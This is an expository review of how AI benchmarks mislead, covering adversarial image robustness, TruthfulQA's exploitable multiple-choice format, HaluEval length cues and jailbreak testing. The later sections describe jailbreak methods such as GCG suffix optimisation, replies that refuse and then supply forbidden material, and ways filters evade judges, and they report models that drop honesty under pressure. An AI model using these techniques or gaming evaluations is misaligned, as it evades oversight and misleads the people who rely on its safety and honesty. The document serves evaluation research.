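If the logits are 5, 3 and 1 and the first class is correct, the loss is −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5. Multiplying all three logits by 100 gives −200/400, which is still −0.5. AutoAttack uses a variant that targets nine wrong classes in turn.

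The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change that causes an error. The fourth, Square Attack, makes random changes and keeps those that help, using up to 5,000 queries per image. It doesn't use gradients, so a defence can't stop it merely by hiding them.

Each attack fails badly on some defences. One CIFAR-10 network kept 89.48% accuracy against the first attack and 0% against the second. On another, FAB found no image changes that caused errors, while Square Attack reduced accuracy from 79.28% to 20.44%.

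### What the re-scoring found

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models without random components. Robust accuracy was lower than originally reported for all but one, where the difference was 0.03 percentage points. It fell by more than 10 points for thirteen models and by more than 30 for eight. The robust accuracy of one MNIST defence fell from 64.25% to zero. In seven of nine further tests of randomised defences, robust accuracy fell by more than 10 points.

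Retesting lowered the scores of adversarially trained networks by less. Accuracy under attack for the CIFAR-10 network by Mądry and colleagues fell from 47.04% to 44.04%. Some later defences that had reported much higher figures proved weaker than this early network, including one that had claimed 66.9% and scored 26.93%.

### A ranking with an entry requirement

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) built *RobustBench*, a public ranking based on AutoAttack. The maintainers run the attack themselves on models that developers submit. They exclude classifiers that have zero gradients, make random choices or run an optimisation loop for each image. These exclusions roughly match the three kinds of obfuscated gradients that Athalye's team described in 2018. The maintainers excluded these classifiers to keep the ranking reliable, and acknowledged that doing so could bias it.

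AutoAttack can still overestimate the robustness of a model that meets the conditions. k-Winners-Take-All, one of the defences that Tramèr's team broke, kept 18.50% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with the 52.4% its developers had reported. Repeating Square Attack from 30 starting points lowered that to 7.40%. The maintainers had noticed that Square Attack did much better on this model than the gradient attacks, which is a known sign of a hidden gradient. AutoAttack now prints a warning when Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points beyond what the gradient attacks achieved.

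The ranking also lists the lowest accuracy that any attack has produced for each model, which has changed the order at the top. MeanSparse, a 2024 add-on that suppresses small variations in a network's internal values, scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, which would be the record. According to RobustBench, an attack that replaced the add-on with a smooth function when computing gradients reduced this to 73.10%, below the 73.71% that the same network scores without the add-on. On another CIFAR-10 network, the score with MeanSparse fell from 72.08% to 68.94%, compared with 71.07% without it. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) still gives the uncorrected 75.28% as the accuracy of the most robust model.

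### The CIFAR-10 record

The RobustBench ranking with the most entries uses CIFAR-10 and lets an attacker change each colour value by up to 8/255, or about 3% of its range. The table shows the best entry from selected years and its accuracy under the strongest attack recorded against it.

| Year | Approach | Accuracy on ordinary images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Mądry's adversarial training | 87.14% | 44.04% |
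| 2019 | Extra unlabelled images | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| 2020 | Larger network and extra images | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 2021 | Changed data augmentation and extra images | 92.23% | 66.56% |
| 2023 | New network design and 50 million synthetic images | 93.27% | 71.07% |
| 2024 | Larger network and 300 million synthetic images | 93.68% | 73.71% |

All six use some form of adversarial training. The gains are large, since an ordinary network on the same list gets 94.78% without an attack and 0% with one. Not all of the gains came from using more computation. One network in the 2024 entry's paper was less than a third the size of an earlier record holder and used the same training computation, but scored 71.59% instead of 70.69%.

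In April 2026, the ranking had no entry newer than 2024. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026), published in June, also lists the 73.71% model first. Work on the problem has continued elsewhere. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) reports higher accuracy on ordinary images and under AutoAttack from adding information from inside an image generator to a leading training method. But much of the field has moved on to language models, which may explain the lack of new entries as well as any technical limit does.

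Robust networks also make more mistakes on unaltered images. Bunzel compared 98 robust CIFAR-10 models with the best ordinary classifier, which gets 99.50% of test images right. The robust models were 12 percentage points less accurate on average, and the ten most robust were about 6 points less accurate. Part of this gap comes from differences in network design. The average gap was 7.6 points against ordinary networks of the same or a similar design.

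On a harder dataset with 100 classes and the same limit on image changes, the best entry in RobustBench has 75.22% accuracy without an attack but only 42.66% under attack.

Researchers in the field do not call the problem solved. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), who set the CIFAR-10 record, describe it as "still unsolved" in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which doubts the field's progress on language models, describes even such "toy" problems as "largely unsolved".

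### Would a person score 100%?

To estimate how high the score could go, Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks of different sizes on synthetic data of varying amount and quality, then fitted curves to the results. The curves level off near 90%, which is about where they put human performance. They estimated that reaching human performance would take roughly 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips then available. This estimate is necessarily rough because it extends the trend almost nine orders of magnitude beyond the record model, which used somewhat more than 10²¹ operations.

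To find out why the curves stop short of 100%, the researchers looked at the 2,629 of 10,000 attacked test images that their best network misclassified. Three members of the team and GPT-4 classified each one. If the three people would also have classified the other 7,371 images correctly, their average accuracy on the whole set would be 90.46%, which implies that they recognised about 64% of the images the network got wrong.

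This is not a human score on the same test, because the attack searched for changes that fooled the network. A search aimed at people might have fooled them more often. Three team members are also a very small sample, and nobody checked the assumption about the 7,371 images.

More importantly, some attacked images no longer matched their labels. The researchers counted an image as valid if at least two of the four classifiers gave the original label, or if one person did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 of the 2,629 images were invalid. Some had become too unclear to recognise. In 39% of the invalid images, most of the people and the network chose the same wrong class, so the attack had in effect turned the image into a picture of a different object. A classifier that identifies the new object is marked wrong, even though most people gave the same answer.

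Removing the 727 invalid images raises the network's score to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%. The network's score was bound to rise, because the researchers looked for invalid images only among those it had misclassified. The same attack on a different network would produce different images, so the 727 cannot serve as a permanent list of images to remove from the test.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a comparison of image classifiers, cites further criticism of AutoAttack from earlier work: the attack alters images so much that a detector can easily spot them, and its results depend on image resolution. The paper used weaker attacks in its own tests because AutoAttack reduced nearly every network without adversarial training to below 10% accuracy, which made them hard to tell apart. Using weaker attacks is reasonable for comparing ordinary networks, but not for testing a claim of robustness.

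### MNIST and the choice of distance

On MNIST, scores came much closer to the target. The usual limit on the change to each pixel is 0.3 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, about ten times the CIFAR-10 limit. In Croce and Hein's re-test, the best model classified 98.38% of ordinary digits correctly and 93.96% under attack. Four other models stayed above 90% under attack.

Robustness to small changes is easier to achieve on MNIST because its digits are almost entirely white strokes on a black background. An attacker who can change each pixel by at most 0.3 can raise a black pixel from 0 to 0.3 and lower a white one from 1 to 0.7. A classifier can remove both changes by first setting every value above 0.5 to white and every other value to black. This recovers the original image, except for the grey pixels at the edges of strokes, without using any information about the shapes of digits.

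Thresholding does nothing against an attacker who may change only a few pixels, but by any amount. If five black pixels become white, they stay white after thresholding. Changing those five pixels from 0 to 1 moves the image a Euclidean distance of √5, or about 2.2, which is less than the 0.3 × √784 = 8.4 from raising all 784 pixels by 0.3.

Schott and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the First Adversarially Robust Neural Network Model on MNIST*, found that Mądry's MNIST model resisted small changes to each pixel but was highly vulnerable when they instead limited the number of changed pixels or the Euclidean distance. They also found that it did little better than a simple conversion of the image to black and white. The score at a per-pixel limit of 0.3 still stands, since it concerned only one kind of change, but these results refute the broader claim that the network had become robust at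 recognising digits.

In the AutoAttack results, Square Attack found more errors than any of the three gradient attacks on eight of the nine MNIST models. On the ninth, both kinds of attack reduced accuracy to zero. This is consistent with the networks having learned something like a threshold, whose slope is zero almost everywhere, although other causes could produce the same pattern.

RobustBench would not reveal this kind of weakness, because it tests each model under the limit its developers trained it for. It ranks models separately for limits on maximum pixel change and on Euclidean distance. Croce and colleagues mentioned combined tests as a possible extension.

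### What a certificate proves

A certificate is a mathematical proof that a classifier gives a particular image the same label after any permitted change. A classifier's robust accuracy is at least the share of test images that it labels correctly and that have a certificate.

For a classifier that computes a weighted sum, the proof is one line of arithmetic. Suppose the correct class scores 2.0 points higher than the next class, and the absolute values of the weights that produce this lead add up to 6. If no pixel can change by more than 0.3, the lead can shrink by at most 6 × 0.3 = 1.8. The lead stays at 0.2 or more, so the answer cannot change.

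A simple way to certify a network with several layers is to compute, layer by layer, the range of values each unit can take. These ranges tend to become too wide. Suppose one layer makes two copies of a pixel value and the next subtracts one from the other. The result is always zero, but if the pixel can lie anywhere between 0.2 and 0.8, a calculation that treats the copies separately allows any result from −0.6 to 0.6. The method can therefore fail to certify images on which the network is robust, particularly if developers did not train the network with the proof in mind.

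When developers prove a minimum robust accuracy for their model, its true score can be known almost exactly. The developers of the best MNIST model in Croce and Hein's test had proved a robust accuracy of at least 93.32%. AutoAttack put it at no more than 93.96%, so the true figure is known to within 64 of 10,000 test images. The bounds for a certified CIFAR-10 model in the RobustBench ranking are similarly close, at 32.24% and 32.64%. But that model gets only 44.73% of ordinary images right, and the best model without a proof is more than twice as accurate under attack.

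A certificate says nothing about changes outside the limit. A proof for a maximum pixel change of 0.3 does not cover five pixels that turn from black to white. Nor does it establish that the answer is correct for every permitted change, only that it stays the same. Those are equivalent only if the right answer stays the same too. Write f for the classifier and h for the label a careful person would give, and suppose both agree on the original image x. If a permitted change d alters what the person sees, then

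> f(x + d) = f(x) = h(x) ≠ h(x + d)

The first equality is the certificate, a proof that the classifier cannot change its answer. In this case, it also proves that the classifier gets the altered image wrong.

In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) altered MNIST images within the range for which a model had a robustness certificate. Human labellers assigned the altered images to a different class, while the model's classification provably stayed the same. The certificate was mathematically sound, but whoever set the limit had assumed that no permitted change would turn one digit into another. The invalid images found by Bartoldson's team show that the same assumption sometimes fails on CIFAR-10, where the limit is much smaller.

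### The reply that the test is only a minimum

Defenders of small-change tests reply that they never offered them as proof of general robustness. They consider passing necessary but not sufficient, much as Carlini and colleagues argued in 2019. Croce and colleagues say this in the paper that introduced RobustBench, and add that a good score does not guarantee safety in real use. Rando and colleagues also accept small-change robustness as a meaningful necessary condition, which gave researchers a way to compare methods numerically.

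The record supports this reply, at least for the maintainers. They stated a narrow threat model, corrected scores when someone found a better attack, and claimed only what they had measured.

Some evidence also suggests that the test measures more than its narrow target. Among the models Croce and colleagues compared, those with higher robust accuracy also tended to do better on blurred or noisy pictures and on photographs from other sources. Better accuracy on ordinary images may explain part of this, since the two often rise together. However, models trained to withstand changes in maximum pixel value were often worse at recognising pictures that belonged to none of the classes they were trained on.

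However, a perfect score is necessary only if every permitted change leaves the right answer intact. If some changes alter the right answer, a classifier that agrees with people on every image will score below 100%, and one that scores 100% must be wrong about some images. The difference may be small if the limit on changes is well chosen, but it matters most for scores near 100%, when a developer might want to declare the problem solved.

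CIFAR-10 is still far from that point. After Bartoldson and colleagues set aside the 727 invalid images, there were still 1,902 images, or 19% of the test set, that their network misclassified even though they passed as valid pictures of the original object.

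## TruthfulQA and the measurement of truthfulness

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) is a set of questions that tests whether a language model repeats popular falsehoods. For example, a model asked how long a goldfish's memory is should not answer "three seconds". Unlike the image benchmarks, it involves no attacker. The multiple-choice version became a standard test of truthfulness, and the best score rose from about chance in 2021 to 80.8% in late 2024. An audit in January 2025 found that two simple rules could in theory score almost as well without the question, but the evidence suggests that models mostly had not used such rules.

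### How the 2021 test worked

Language models learn by predicting text that people have written, so they can learn people's mistakes. Lin and colleagues call a false answer an "imitative falsehood" if it is likely to occur in the kind of text a model was trained on. A larger model learns its training text better, so it should make fewer arithmetic errors but may repeat popular myths more often.

The researchers wrote all 817 questions themselves, in 38 categories that include health, law, finance and politics, and designed the benchmark to be hard for OpenAI's GPT-3. They tested an initial batch on the largest version of the model and discarded the questions it consistently answered correctly, which left 437. They then used this experience to write another 380 without testing them.

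In the main version of TruthfulQA, the model answers each question in a sentence, and a person judges whether the answer is true. An answer counts as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so a model that always answered "No comment" would score 100%. TruthfulQA therefore also records whether each answer is informative.

The best model, GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthful answers, was truthful on 58% of questions, compared with 94% for humans. Only 21% of its answers were both true and informative, compared with 87% for humans. The human figures come from one person, who answered 250 of the questions with internet access and a suggested two minutes for each. The smallest model in the study was also truthful on 58% of questions, but only 8% of its answers were both true and informative.

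Larger models were generally less truthful. With the standard prompt, the share of true answers fell from 37% for the smallest GPT-3 to 20% for the largest. This was partly because the small model often said nothing relevant. The share of informative answers rose with size from 73% to 98%, and the share of answers that were both true and informative rose slightly, from 14% to 18%.

Two checks suggested that the larger models were imitating human errors. When the researchers changed one to three words to turn a question into ordinary trivia, larger models did better than smaller ones. GPT-3 wrongly said that fortune cookies originated in China, for example, but correctly said that chocolate chip cookies originated in the United States. Rewording the original questions without changing their meaning made little difference, so unusual phrasing probably did not cause the errors.

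The multiple-choice version used the same questions, but the model did not see the options side by side. The tester calculated how probable the model found each answer, given the question. *No One Size Fits All* (2026), a study of ways to reduce false output, describes the two scoring methods. In MC1, one option is correct, and the model's choice is the option it finds most probable. In MC2, several options may be correct, and the score for a question is

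> total probability of the true answers / total probability of all the answers

In 2021, no model did significantly better than guessing.

### Rising scores, but no claim of a solution

Newer models soon did better, including one that could search the web and others that developers had trained on human preferences. Among the largest of these models, scores again rose with size, but slowly. Lin and colleagues calculated that if the trend were linear, a model with 10²⁰ parameters would score only 48% on the multiple-choice version. They correctly expected faster progress. GPT-4 scored about 60% on MC1 at its release in 2023, and the best published score in November 2024 was 80.8%.

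The multiple-choice version was popular because it needs no human judges. OpenAI reported it for GPT-4, and it was part of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a widely used ranking of openly available models. Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber (2025), in *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?*, counted 71% of the tasks in OpenAI's GPT-4 report as multiple choice, but estimated that only about 7% of requests in a collection of ChatGPT conversations were for evaluating or comparing answers.

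No developer or researcher appears to have called truthfulness solved because of these scores. But developers often report that their models are becoming more "truthful", according to *A benchmark for measuring honesty in AI systems*, which announced a test called MASK. Lin and colleagues had warned in 2021 that a good score on TruthfulQA would not show that a model was truthful in specialised subjects. They also noted that the benchmark did not cover long texts or extended conversations.

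It is also doubtful that the benchmark was saturated. Stanford AIMS's *TruthfulQA-MC*, a database of MC1 results for 150 models, lists it as not saturated. The three highest scores on LLM Stats' *TruthfulQA Leaderboard* are 77.5%, 66.9% and 66.4%. But those scores belong to small, openly available models from Microsoft and IBM, so they don't show whether the benchmark still distinguishes between the strongest systems.

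### Answering without the question

By 2025, many testers had switched from scoring each answer separately to showing the model all the options at once and asking it to choose, which let it compare them. Alex Turner and Mark Kurzeja used a sample of 256 MC1 questions to examine how much such comparisons could reveal. Turner, who posts as TurnTrout, announced the results in *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025).

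They used two rules. The first was to eliminate any option that, if true, would make another option true as well, since only one option is correct. The second was to pick the odd one out. Both rules often work because Lin and colleagues had written many of the answers as paraphrases of one another, to help recognise differently worded replies in the open-ended version. In the multiple-choice version, the paraphrases became separate options that gave the same wrong answer.

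One question asks whether water can be turned into wine.

| Option, in short | Elimination | Odd one out |
|---|---|---|
| No, it cannot | Stays | The only "no" |
| Yes, through miracles | Goes, because the last option would also be true | |
| Yes, Jesus did it | Goes, for the same reason | |
| Yes, it can | Stays | |

A random guess has a 25% chance of being right. Elimination leaves two options and raises the chance to 50%. Choosing the odd one out gives "no", the correct answer. Neither rule requires knowledge of water or wine.

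Turner and Kurzeja combined the rules by working out which options each one left and guessing among the smaller set.

| Method | Accuracy on MC1 |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 22.4% |
| Elimination where possible, otherwise guessing | 57.1% |
| GPT-4 at release | 60% |
| Both rules, applied by Gemini 1.5 Pro | 66.6% |
| Always picking the odd one out | 73% |
| Both rules, in theory | 79.6% |
| Best published score, November 2024 | 80.8% |

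The 79.6% accuracy depends on applying the rules exactly as Turner labelled the questions. When Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro had to decide which options implied others and which stood out, accuracy fell to 66.6%. At least one of the rules worked on all but 37 of the 256 questions.

Turner first wrote that elimination alone settled 38.2% of the questions. After a colleague, Alex Cloud, pointed out a logical error, he changed the figure to "at least 25%" without relabeling the questions. He noted that his accuracy figure for elimination was probably slightly too high and that the 79.6% might be too, but he did not think the error affected his conclusions.

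Gemini did not see the questions, but the options often revealed them. Anyone who reads "No, water cannot be turned into wine" can tell what was asked. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice tests, therefore distinguishes between a model that picks an answer from a shallow cue and one that works out the question from the options. Gemini may have worked out some of the questions, so the 66.6% doesn't necessarily come from the two rules alone.

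The possible effect on a score is still large. If a model knows the answer to a share k of the questions and gets a share g of the rest right by other means, then

> score = k + (1 − k) × g

With blind guessing, g is 22.4%, and a score of 80.8% implies that the model can answer about 75% of the questions without guessing. If the model applies the two rules as well as Gemini did, g is 66.6%, and the same score implies that it can answer only about 43% without them. This assumes that the rules work equally well on questions the model can answer without them and questions it can't.

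### The authors' reply

Turner sent the benchmark's authors a draft, and two of them replied, with a colleague, in *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* (Evans, Chua and Lin, 2025). They agreed that the old format could inflate scores and released a version with two options per question. They chose each wrong answer by hand so that it stated the relevant misconception and, where possible, resembled the correct answer in form and length. They dropped 27 questions that had no suitable wrong answer, which left 790.

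They also defended the earlier results. In the original procedure, the model judged each option separately and couldn't look for the odd one out. Their tests in 2021 and 2022 had suggested that models did not make significant use of such shortcuts. They then ran a range of models on both versions and found that the scores were very similar and closely correlated. Nearly all the models did better with two options. If the extra options had provided useful clues, capable models should have done better with more options.

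The formula predicts different two-option scores for two models that both score about 81% on MC1. If one answers 75% of the questions from knowledge and guesses blindly on the rest, its score should rise to about 88%. If the other answers only 43% from knowledge and relies on the rules for the rest, its score should fall to about 71%. Nearly all the models did better with two options, so they can't have been using the shortcuts as effectively as Gemini did in the audit, unless the new version offered them other clues. They may still have used the shortcuts to some extent, because a model that was right on 40% of the questions it couldn't answer from knowledge on MC1, instead of 22%, would also have done better with two options.

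According to Turner, the authors found that models probably don't use the shortcuts when they answer without seeing worked examples. Worked examples may change this. Gemini 1.5 Pro reached 95.5% with 256 of them in its prompt, and it may have learned the pattern of the options, or simply what kind of answer the test counted as correct. Lin and colleagues intended the benchmark for use without examples and suspected in 2021 that including them would overstate a model's truthfulness.

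Evans and colleagues concluded that past results were probably valid but strongly recommended the new two-option version because future models might exploit the flaw in the old one. They thought Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model they tested, was probably close to human performance on the new version, although nobody had measured how well humans do on it.

They also saw evidence of real improvement. Among models that do equally well on general ability tests, those given further training after learning to predict text score well above those without it. That suggests the training makes models more inclined to tell the truth, not just more knowledgeable.

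*Truth Neurons* (2025), a study of how models represent truth internally, switched to the new version because of the audit. But *No One Size Fits All* still used MC1 in 2026 so that its results could be compared across methods. *TriEval* (2026), a low-cost set of safety tests, also uses multiple choice because that format gives a clear right or wrong result.

### Clues in the two-choice version

Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small language model to pick the correct answer from the options without seeing the question. Where a benchmark had no separate training questions, they trained on half the items and tested on the other half. On the two-choice TruthfulQA, the model was right 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

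Some of that 83% may reflect knowledge. A model that has read about lemmings can recognise the myth that they follow one another off cliffs, whatever the question was. Chandak and colleagues show that the two kinds of answer can be told apart without the question, but they also note that an ordinary model doesn't necessarily use the same clues when it can see the question.

Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, left out knowledge almost entirely. Their team, based mainly at the University of Utah, trained a simple statistical classifier on six properties of each answer:

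- whether it opens with a negation
- how many negations it contains
- how much it hedges
- how many words it has
- how long its words are
- how varied its vocabulary is

The classifier labelled 68.9% of answers correctly as true or false. Negation mattered most, and accuracy fell to 62.5% when the researchers removed the count of negations. About a quarter of the true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones. This difference is partly legitimate, since the natural reply to a question about a myth is often "no". But a model that learned only to prefer answers beginning with "no" would also gain points.

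The paper compares the 68.9% with 66.9%, which it gives as the best model score on the LLM Stats leaderboard as of May 2026. The leaderboard has also shown a top score of 77.5%. Either way, the comparison means little, because the models on the leaderboard had to answer questions, while the classifier only labelled answers.

Namjoo and colleagues removed the pairs that contributed most to the pattern. On the remaining 476, the classifier's accuracy was 52.2%, close to guessing. The ranking of 14 openly available models stayed largely the same, with a correlation of 0.915 between their scores on the full and reduced sets. For random subsets of the same size, the average correlation was 0.961, and 8% were below 0.915. The surface cues therefore seem to have had little effect on how the models ranked, although they could still have raised every score.

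The cues are more harmful when researchers use the benchmark for training. The Utah team trained nine classifiers, each built on an existing language model, to separate true answers from false ones, then tested them on 131 new pairs whose false answers had the cues usually found in true ones. A classifier based on a small Llama model was right only 26.7% of the time after training on the full benchmark, much worse than guessing, and 45.0% of the time after training on the 476 cleaned pairs. Five of the nine classifiers improved significantly.

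Some researchers train on TruthfulQA. *Towards Lightweight Reliability* (2026), which proposes a method for reducing false output, uses the best correct and best incorrect answers for training and holds out other questions for testing. Testing on separate questions prevents a model from succeeding by memorising answers, but it doesn't remove surface patterns that the training and test questions share.

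### HaluEval and the length of an answer

A hallucination is, roughly, a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. HaluEval tests whether a model can recognise one by showing it a question, background information and a possible answer. Turner and Kurzeja found that in the question-answering part, the hallucinated answers were usually longer. A rule that labelled every answer of more than 27 characters a hallucination was right 93.3% of the time, compared with 62.6% for GPT-3.5. The best length rule also beat GPT-3.5 on dialogues (82.6%) and summaries (67.4%).

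GPT-3.5's low score suggests that it was not using length this way and that the flaw had not inflated its result. But a developer who trained a hallucination detector on these examples could get an excellent score from a system that mostly measured length.

The Utah audit confirmed the pattern, finding that hallucinated answers averaged 11.2 words and accurate ones 2.3. The six-property classifier would correctly rank a randomly chosen hallucinated answer against a randomly chosen accurate one about 97% of the time. The flaw also spread to HaluBench, a later benchmark that took 10,000 of its 14,900 test examples directly from this part of HaluEval.

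### Returning to open-ended answers

A model that has to write its own answer has none of these clues. Chandak and colleagues therefore recommend giving the model only the question and having a second model compare its reply with a reference answer. They tested this on mathematics problems, where a program can check the answers. Agreement with the program's verdicts, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.97 even when a small model did the comparison. For multiple choice it was 0.26, mainly because models got credit for problems they couldn't solve without the options.

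This is close to the original design of TruthfulQA. Lin and colleagues trained a version of GPT-3 to replace the human judges. It agreed with them on 90% to 96% of answers from the main models, but it tended to mark long or carefully qualified answers as false. *CHORD* (2026), a method for detecting hallucinations, uses the open-ended version of TruthfulQA and compares each reply with the correct and incorrect reference answers.

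Open-ended tests still need a correct answer key. *Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models with Metamorphic Relations* (2025) checked TruthfulQA against sources such as government agencies, found missing and outdated answers, and updated 238 of the 817 entries. Some facts had changed since 2021, and others will, because the benchmark includes questions such as when the most recent pandemic occurred.

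### What a high score can mean

A model may score well on TruthfulQA because it has learned more facts, because it exploits the format, or because its answers match what it represents as true instead of repeating what people commonly say. The audits dealt with the format, but separating knowledge from honesty is harder, particularly because TruthfulQA scores rise with general ability. Evans and colleagues accept that a good score requires both background knowledge and what they call a "truthful orientation". If every developer trained models for that orientation equally well, the remaining differences in scores would mostly reflect knowledge.

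A model that has learned the myth that goldfish have a three-second memory and repeats it is inaccurate but honest. Another model answers correctly when someone asks neutrally, but is dishonest when it agrees with a user who insists on the myth. TruthfulQA includes only the neutral question, so the second model gets full marks.

A model can also avoid every famous myth and still invent obscure facts. *HalluLens* (2025) tests this with 5,000 questions generated from Wikipedia articles, for example who played the flute on a particular album. It generates new questions for each evaluation so that models can't have memorised them, and notes that TruthfulQA has probably leaked into training data. The table shows results for four of the 13 models tested.

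| Model | Declined to answer | Wrong when it did answer | Correct answers overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.1% | 45.2% | 52.6% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 56.8% | 26.8% | 31.6% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 56.7% | 56.2% | 19.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 13.9% | 85.2% | 12.7% |

These models date from 2024, and newer ones may do better. The test also deliberately includes many obscure topics, so its error rates do not reflect everyday use. But they show that models still often gave false answers when TruthfulQA scores were already high.

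### Declining to answer

In the same results, which model ranks higher depends on how "I don't know" is scored. GPT-4o gave many more correct answers than Llama 3.1 405B, but it also gave wrong answers to about 43% of all the questions, compared with about 12% for Llama. With one point for a correct answer, none for declining and minus one for a wrong answer, GPT-4o scores about 9 points per 100 questions and Llama about 20. By TruthfulQA's definition, which counts declining as truthful, GPT-4o would score 57% and Llama 88%.

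The best scoring rule depends on how much harm an error does. A wrong guess is harmless in a pub quiz, but a wrong drug dose can be much worse than no answer. HalluLens counts declining to answer as a failure because its questions come from material the models have probably seen in training.

Some factual tests do not measure this kind of caution. In *Introducing SimpleQA*, OpenAI describes two older factual benchmarks as saturated and presents a harder set of short questions. In Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified*, a revised version, models are told to give their best guess and that there is no penalty for being wrong. A higher score therefore shows greater factual knowledge, but does not show that a model can recognise when it lacks an answer.

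*Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy*, by Hacks/Hackers, describes Google's Gemini models as giving more comprehensive answers, OpenAI's GPT models as making fewer errors but sometimes leaving things out, and Anthropic's Claude models as more cautious overall. Models also did substantially better when they could search the web, which gives them access to more facts but doesn't make them more likely to report those facts honestly.

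### Testing honesty separately

MASK, developed in collaboration with Scale AI, was designed to measure honesty separately from accuracy. Across more than 1,000 scenarios, it compares a model's statements with what the model appears to believe, rather than with the truth. A model can therefore pass while repeating a myth it appears to believe, and it fails if it contradicts its own apparent belief, even if the statement is true. According to the announcement, models do not necessarily become more honest as they get larger. Higher accuracy scores are therefore weak evidence of greater honesty.

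A tester has to infer what a model believes from its answers to neutral questions. Lin and colleagues avoided this inference in 2021 by judging only whether a statement was true, because they saw no systematic way to establish whether a model "knows" something. MASK can detect when a model changes its answer under pressure, but it could miss a model that gives the same false answer every time.

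## Jailbreak defences tested on fixed lists of attacks

In 2023 and 2024, researchers published standard lists of forbidden requests and attacks for testing how well a language model resists jailbreaks, which are users' deliberate attempts to get a harmful answer. By mid-2024, several defences had brought the attack success rate on these tests close to zero. Human testers broke some of these defences within months, and in 2025 a team that included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind broke or badly weakened all twelve defences it examined.

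### Requests, attacks and a judge

AdvBench (2023) is a list of harmful requests published with GCG, an automated attack that appends a string of characters to a request and keeps altering the string to make the model more likely to begin its reply by agreeing. HarmBench (2024) combines requests, such as those for help with weapons or phishing emails, with a collection of attacks and a language model trained to judge the replies. JailbreakBench (2024) has a smaller set of requests, a shared store of attack prompts and a public ranking.

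A common version of the HarmBench test uses 240 requests. If an attack gets harmful replies to six of them, the attack success rate is 2.5%. Testers who run several attacks can average the success rates or count a request as broken if any attack succeeds on it. If six attacks each succeed on six requests, with no overlap, the average is 2.5% but the combined rate is 15%.

Some attacks, including GCG, need access to the model's internals. Others need only its replies, and use a second language model to reword the request after each refusal. Many developers run neither kind against their own defence, and instead reuse a fixed list of prompts that worked on earlier models, so the attacks don't adapt to the defence being tested.

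*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) attributes the habit of testing jailbreak defences on fixed lists of attacks to automated attacks on text being weak and requiring a lot of computation. Text is harder to attack automatically than images because words, unlike pixels, can't be adjusted slightly in whichever direction helps the attacker. GCG, an automated attack, makes 256,000 queries to the model (500 steps of 512 queries) to optimise a suffix of about 20 words or word fragments, and skilled people still routinely do better by trial and error.

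### How judges err in both directions

Early tests searched each reply for stock refusal phrases and counted the attack as successful if they found none. Many tests still count any reply that isn't a refusal as harmful, even if its content is harmless, according to Rando and colleagues. This is how the translation attack that Nguyen's team examined could appear to succeed 96% of the time.

Checking for refusals can also miss harmful replies. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) tested three Anthropic models and read a random sample of the replies that all five judge models had rated harmful. About a fifth opened with a refusal, a warning or an educational framing and then supplied the forbidden material. A phrase filter would have marked many of these as safe, and so might a person who read only the first lines.

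Most researchers now use a language model to judge whether an attack succeeded, but verdicts vary widely between judges. Franco gave 6,840 apparently successful attacks to five models from different companies. GPT-6 Astra Pro classified 66.5% as harmful and Gemini 3.8 Flash only 20.0%. For the same set of replies from Claude Opus 4.8, the measured attack success rate was 10.39% when success required a harmful verdict from at least one judge, 5.76% when it required at least four, and 1.37% when it required all five.

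A judge can also have the same blind spots as the defence it is grading. Suppose a model gives 100 harmful replies, and the judge and the developer's output filter can each detect 80 of them. If they detect the same 80, the filter blocks those, the judge fails to flag the other 20, and the reported attack success rate is 0% when the true rate is 20%. If the filter's errors were unrelated to the judge's, the judge would flag about 16 of the 20 that got through. Rando and colleagues warn that a filter built like the judge can get a near-perfect score without stopping the attacks that the judge misses.

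Automated attacks can exploit a weak scoring rule too. In one of Nasr's experiments, an attack program had to make a model print a word of the program's choice. It learned to repeat a string many times, because language models tend to continue a repetition. This raised the score but was not evidence about the defence. The researchers therefore checked by hand that their successful attacks did not depend on flaws in the scoring.

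Human checking also has limits. Rando and colleagues point out that people without expert knowledge struggle to tell whether bomb-making instructions would work.

### The claim for Circuit Breakers

*Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan et al., June 2024) proposed a defence that works on a model's internal state. Ordinary safety training teaches a model to refuse, but leaves it able to produce harmful text if an attack gets past the refusal. Circuit Breakers is meant to disrupt the model as it begins to write such text, whatever the prompt.

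The developers start with two collections of text. One contains harmful replies, and the other contains ordinary conversations and appropriate refusals. They run each text through the original model and through a copy that they are training, then compare the two models' representations, the long lists of numbers that each computes internally while processing the text. Training reduces

> c₁ · max(0, cos(r, r′)) on harmful text + c₂ · ‖r − r′‖ on ordinary text

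where r is the original model's representation and r′ the copy's. The cosine is 1 if the two point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The first term therefore pushes the copy's state on harmful text away from the original until the two are unrelated, and the maximum stops it from pushing further. The second keeps the copy's state on ordinary text where it was. Training begins with all the weight on the first term and ends with equal weight on both.

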